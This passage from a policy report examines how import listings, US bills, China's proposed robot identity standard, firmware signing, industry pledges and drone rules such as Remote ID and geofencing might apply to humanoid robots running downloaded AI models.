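The waiver concerns the company that holds the authorisation. An owner who downloads new weights to a laptop beside the robot isn't applying for anything, so the listing doesn't restrict which model the owner uses.

### Why an import rule might encourage local models

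Le Fil Robotique explains the expected move towards local models. A factory manager who worries about foreign surveillance will ask where the robot's camera images go. One way to reassure the manager is to run tasks such as interpreting instructions and responding to unexpected events on a computer in the building instead of a remote server. A small, specialised model may be enough, since a robot that moves boxes around one warehouse doesn't need to answer questions about history.

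This is a prediction about customers, because the listing makes no exception for robots that run AI locally. A foreign robot with a fast enough network connection is covered even if its model never uses the internet. A wired connection counts too, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by removing the Wi-Fi and leaving an Ethernet port.

Keeping data local also doesn't satisfy the listing's supporters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that requiring companies to store data in the United States addresses only part of the risk, because a hostile government might use the robots for physical attacks. A local model wouldn't prevent this if the manufacturer could control the motors through a hidden feature in the built-in software. But Semafor reports that Chinese humanoids in the United States are for now used almost solely for research and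 entertainment, which limits what an attacker could do with them.

If the prediction is right, the listing will also weaken developers' oversight of robots, because a company that replaces a hosted planner with a local one ends the developer's involvement as well as its own reliance on the foreign server.

### Two bills called the GUARD Act

Congress has been considering its own restrictions in two bills with the same name. The House of Representatives included material from both in the annual defence bill it passed on 22 July 2026, six days before the FCC's listing.

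The Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act became section 163 of the House's defence bill. It would bar the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by China or other "foreign adversaries". Private buyers could still import them. Cleary Trade Watch expects little practical effect, since the Pentagon's purchasing is already restricted.

The other bill, Representative John Moolenaar's *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), goes further. It would give national security agencies one year to decide whether humanoids and robot dogs from China and other countries of concern pose an unacceptable risk. If the agencies missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list the robots. The House put only part of this into the defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to start such a review, according to the House Select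 Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026).

The FCC's listing has already done much of what Moolenaar wanted, but his full bill would also cover robots from companies based in China wherever the robots were made. If Unitree built a factory in Texas and bought enough American parts, its robots could avoid the FCC's listing but not Moolenaar's bill.

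His bill also covers software designed to control these robots, if the software counts as communications equipment or a communications service. That might include an online service that operates Unitree robots, but is less likely to include a file of weights. Even if it did, putting the file on the Covered List would have little effect, because nobody needs an FCC authorisation to download it.

The trade group AUVSI, which represents makers of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, supports Moolenaar's bill. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Robbins (2026) argued that restrictions need to be paired with a national robotics strategy and investment in supplies such as rare-earth magnets.

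By mid-October the House and a Senate committee each had their own version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its part on procurement ends at section 155, so the negotiators have either dropped the House's section 163 or moved it elsewhere. Both chambers must still vote on the negotiated text.

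### China's proposed robot identities

China's industry ministry proposed a compulsory ethics standard for humanoids on 2 December 2026. It would apply to robots that work closely with people in settings such as homes, childcare and elderly care. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The standard would set duties for developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers.

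The ministry allowed only a week for public comment, from 3 to 9 December. Unitree, UBTech and AGIBOT are helping to draft the standard, so it will probably be technically feasible, but the companies have an interest in keeping their duties light. The standard is one of nine compulsory standards planned for humanoids. Another would cover data recording, which could help with missing accident logs.

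The idea had appeared in a less binding form in August. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that included common rules for robots' identification codes. Separate guidelines from the science ministry, published on 30 November, call for visible markings that identify a machine as a robot. People's Daily's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) adds that robots must not hide that they aren't human. Such a marking doesn't identify the robot's owner.

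A number printed on the robot's back would be easy to remove or copy. A stronger identifier would use a secure chip holding a secret key that never leaves it. An inspector's device would send the chip a random number, and the chip would use its key to calculate a reply. The device could verify the reply with a matching public key from the manufacturer. Someone who recorded the exchange couldn't reuse it, because each inspection would use a different number.

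The chip would still work after the care-home firm replaced the robot's model, but it would identify only the robot. Investigators would also need an up-to-date register of owners, because the code from a second-hand G1 would otherwise lead them to a previous owner. They would need a record of each installation to find out which weights the robot was running. The robot's computer could calculate a short fingerprint of the weights file and store it with the date, though an owner could avoid this by running the model on a separate laptop.

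A Chinese standard also wouldn't automatically apply to robots sold in Europe. Manufacturers might include the chip anyway to avoid making two versions, but European police could do little with it without access to the register. A home-built robot would have no chip unless its builder added one.

### Locks and terms of use

Robot manufacturers can restrict what owners do without waiting for a law. The most useful technical measure is signed firmware, which protects the robot's built-in software. The manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the robot installs the update only if the signature matches the file. Changing one character of the file makes the signature invalid. If this check works, an owner can't easily remove a speed limit by installing altered software. Unitree robots, however, had a flaw that let them accept altered updates.

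Signed firmware doesn't stop anyone from using a downloaded model. The care-home firm's VLA sends commands through the robot's official programming connection, and the signature check doesn't cover those commands. Only the built-in limits on force and speed would still apply.

A manufacturer could go further and sign approved models, then make the robot accept commands only from those. That would restore much of the control lost when a developer publishes weights. It would also prevent the research and teaching that many people buy a G1 for, and those buyers could switch to a competitor. A skilled owner could get around the restriction by replacing the robot's computer and controlling the motors directly.

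Existing locks, such as the one on Unitree's cheaper versions, have more to do with price than with safety. Hobbyists have published free software that bypasses the Go2's lock by using the phone app's connection. Buying the education version shows that a customer can pay more, but not that their project is safe. Locks can also keep out people who want to improve security, including owners who follow Mayoral-Vilches's advice to hack their own robots to secure them.

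A robot's terms of use, like a model's licence, can be enforced only if someone discovers the breach. Boston Dynamics forbids customers from using its Spot robot dog to harm or intimidate people. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF fitted a Spot with a paintball gun and let internet users control it. Boston Dynamics condemned the project. The company could refuse to service or update a robot used in breach of its terms, but that would hardly deter someone planning a single stunt or attack.

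### The 2022 pledge against armed robots

On 6 October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published a pledge not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponisation. They didn't object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

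Weapons nevertheless appeared on robots that looked like Unitree's. US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from one in 2023. In 2024 an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower, and Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle during a military exercise with Cambodia. Unitree responded that it didn't sell to the Chinese military. That may be true, since an army can buy a mass-produced robot from a dealer.

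These cases show that the pledge couldn't control what buyers did, though they don't prove that Unitree broke its promise. The pledge also didn't bind companies that hadn't signed it, such as Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had appeared with a rifle in 2021. It had even less force over software. Open Robotics developed ROS, free software that many robots use, and could supervise its users no more than the developer of an open-weight model can.

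The promise to explore technical features was potentially more useful, because a feature built into the robot stays with it wherever it goes. But it is hard to design a feature that recognises a weapon. Although the robot can measure the weight on its back, a rifle may weigh about the same as a camera and a spare battery.

### Identity broadcasting on drones

Drones are the closest test of these measures, because people can buy them ready-made or assemble them from parts and free software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began full enforcement of its Remote ID rule in March 2024. The rule applies to drones that owners must register, which includes most that weigh more than 250 grams. In flight, these drones must broadcast an identification number and their position, height and speed. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the pilot's position, while those with an add-on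 module broadcast the takeoff location.

Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver, including some phones, can pick up the broadcast. It contains a number instead of the owner's name, but the FAA can look that number up in its register. If a drone hovers outside someone's bedroom, the police can use the broadcast position to find the pilot while the drone is still in the air.

The rule works best on factory-made drones, because the manufacturer builds in the broadcast and the owner complies without doing anything. The builder of a home-made drone must add a broadcast module or fly only at a site that the FAA has approved for drones without one. Most club hobbyists with a reputation to protect have good reason to obey, but a home-made drone flies just as well without the module.

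Compliance is hard to measure for the same reason. A receiver near a park might detect 70 drones in a day, but it can't detect any that flew without broadcasting. Researchers need a second sensor, such as radar or a camera, to count them all. If radar detected 100 drones that were subject to the rule, compliance would be 70%, but radar can miss small drones or mistake birds for them. Counts of registered drones don't measure compliance either, because an owner can register a drone and still fly it without a working broadcast.

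A broadcast is also of little use if the police don't know how to use it. In June 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that many police agencies knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA had no timetable for giving them direct access to registration details. A robot register would likewise need to let the people who respond to an accident look up the code on the machine.

### Flight limits and open autopilots

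For years DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, used satellite positioning to keep its drones out of areas such as airports. Pilots didn't have to know the rules, because the drone would not take off inside a restricted area and stopped at the boundary if it approached one. Authorised users could ask DJI to unlock some zones. People also sold modified software that removed the limits, but careless hobbyists were unlikely to install it.

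In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It argued that the pilot should be responsible for the flight and that the FAA doesn't require manufacturers to block restricted areas. DJI announced the change days after a small drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, though it had already made similar changes in Europe. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that the automatic limits had contributed to aviation safety.

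DJI changed its drones' behaviour across an entire country with an update. The limits on the drones had depended on the company's own decision, which it could reverse. If a government wants manufacturers to keep a safety lock on robots, it will probably have to require one.

Someone who builds a drone can choose an open-source autopilot, the program that keeps the drone stable and follows a route. ArduPilot, one of the best known, can make the drone turn back or land when it reaches a boundary. The builder sets the boundary and can switch it off. ArduPilot also supports Remote ID, but anyone can edit the code to remove it.

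ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct against helping to weaponise drones. In June 2025 Ukraine reportedly used the software in an attack on Russian military airfields, a use its creators had not envisaged when they began it as a hobby project. The developers had no way to permit or prevent the attack, and the developers of an open-weight robot model would have the same lack of control over how it was used.

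### The listing of foreign drones

The FCC put foreign-made drones on its Covered List on 22 December 2025, seven months before it listed robots. Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* reports that the listing covered essentially all foreign-produced drones and their "critical components". According to Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based On DoW National Security Determination* (2026), those components include flight controllers, cameras, motors and batteries. The drone listing therefore affects home-building more than the robot listing does, although builders can still use parts they own and parts the FCC has already authorised.

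The FCC soon narrowed the drone listing. In January 2026 it temporarily exempted drones and components that had passed a Pentagon security review and those that met the 65% test for American products. These exemptions now last until 2028, and the FCC has also exempted some toy drones. Robot makers may hope for similar treatment, but the Pentagon has no equivalent list of reviewed ground robots.

The restrictions probably reduced imports. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell 60% to 70% from a year earlier after DJI's listing. The restrictions did less to increase American production. An industry source quoted in The Robot Report says the country still lacks a competitive mass-market producer of consumer drones, and that the American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. Another source in the article expects little short-term effect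 on Chinese humanoid companies, because most haven't entered the US market yet.

A fall in imports leaves fewer foreign drones for people to buy, but it doesn't show that the remaining drones are safer. An American-made drone can run the same open autopilot, just as an American-made humanoid can run the same downloaded weights.

### Why the drone rules don't transfer easily indoors

| Measure | Factory-made drone | Home-built drone | Robot inside a building |
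|---|---|---|---|
| Identity broadcast | The manufacturer builds it in | The owner must add a module | Walls weaken the signal, and nobody outside may be listening |
| Limits on location | The manufacturer can set them | The owner can switch them off | Satellite positioning is unreliable, and the danger depends on the task |
| US import listing | It blocks new foreign models | It also covers important foreign parts | It blocks new foreign models but not separate parts |

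Drones share the sky with aircraft, so one authority already has the power to decide who may fly, and its inspectors can watch from the ground. Indoor robots don't use shared airspace, so no similar authority controls where they operate, and inspectors usually need permission or a legal order to enter a home. A hobbyist could run a modified humanoid at home for years without giving the authorities a reason to look.

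A location limit is also less useful for a robot than for a drone. Keeping a drone away from an airport prevents most collisions with airliners, whatever the pilot intends. The care-home robot has to enter room 12 to collect the laundry, and the danger depends on what it does there. A limit could keep the robot out of the medicine store, but it couldn't let the robot pick up a towel in room 12 while preventing it from gripping someone's arm.

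Broadcasting would also create a privacy problem. A drone's signal reveals that someone is flying outdoors, where neighbours could often see the drone anyway. But a burglar could use a care robot's constant signal to find a home with an expensive machine and perhaps a frail resident. Delivery robots on pavements are more like drones, because they move among strangers who may need to find the operator after a collision.

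The care home's staff already know where the robot is. If it hurts someone, they need to know who installed the model, which version it was running and how to reach someone who can fix it. A label on the robot with a registration number and the firm's telephone number would help them more than a radio broadcast, as long as the firm updated the register each time it installed new weights.
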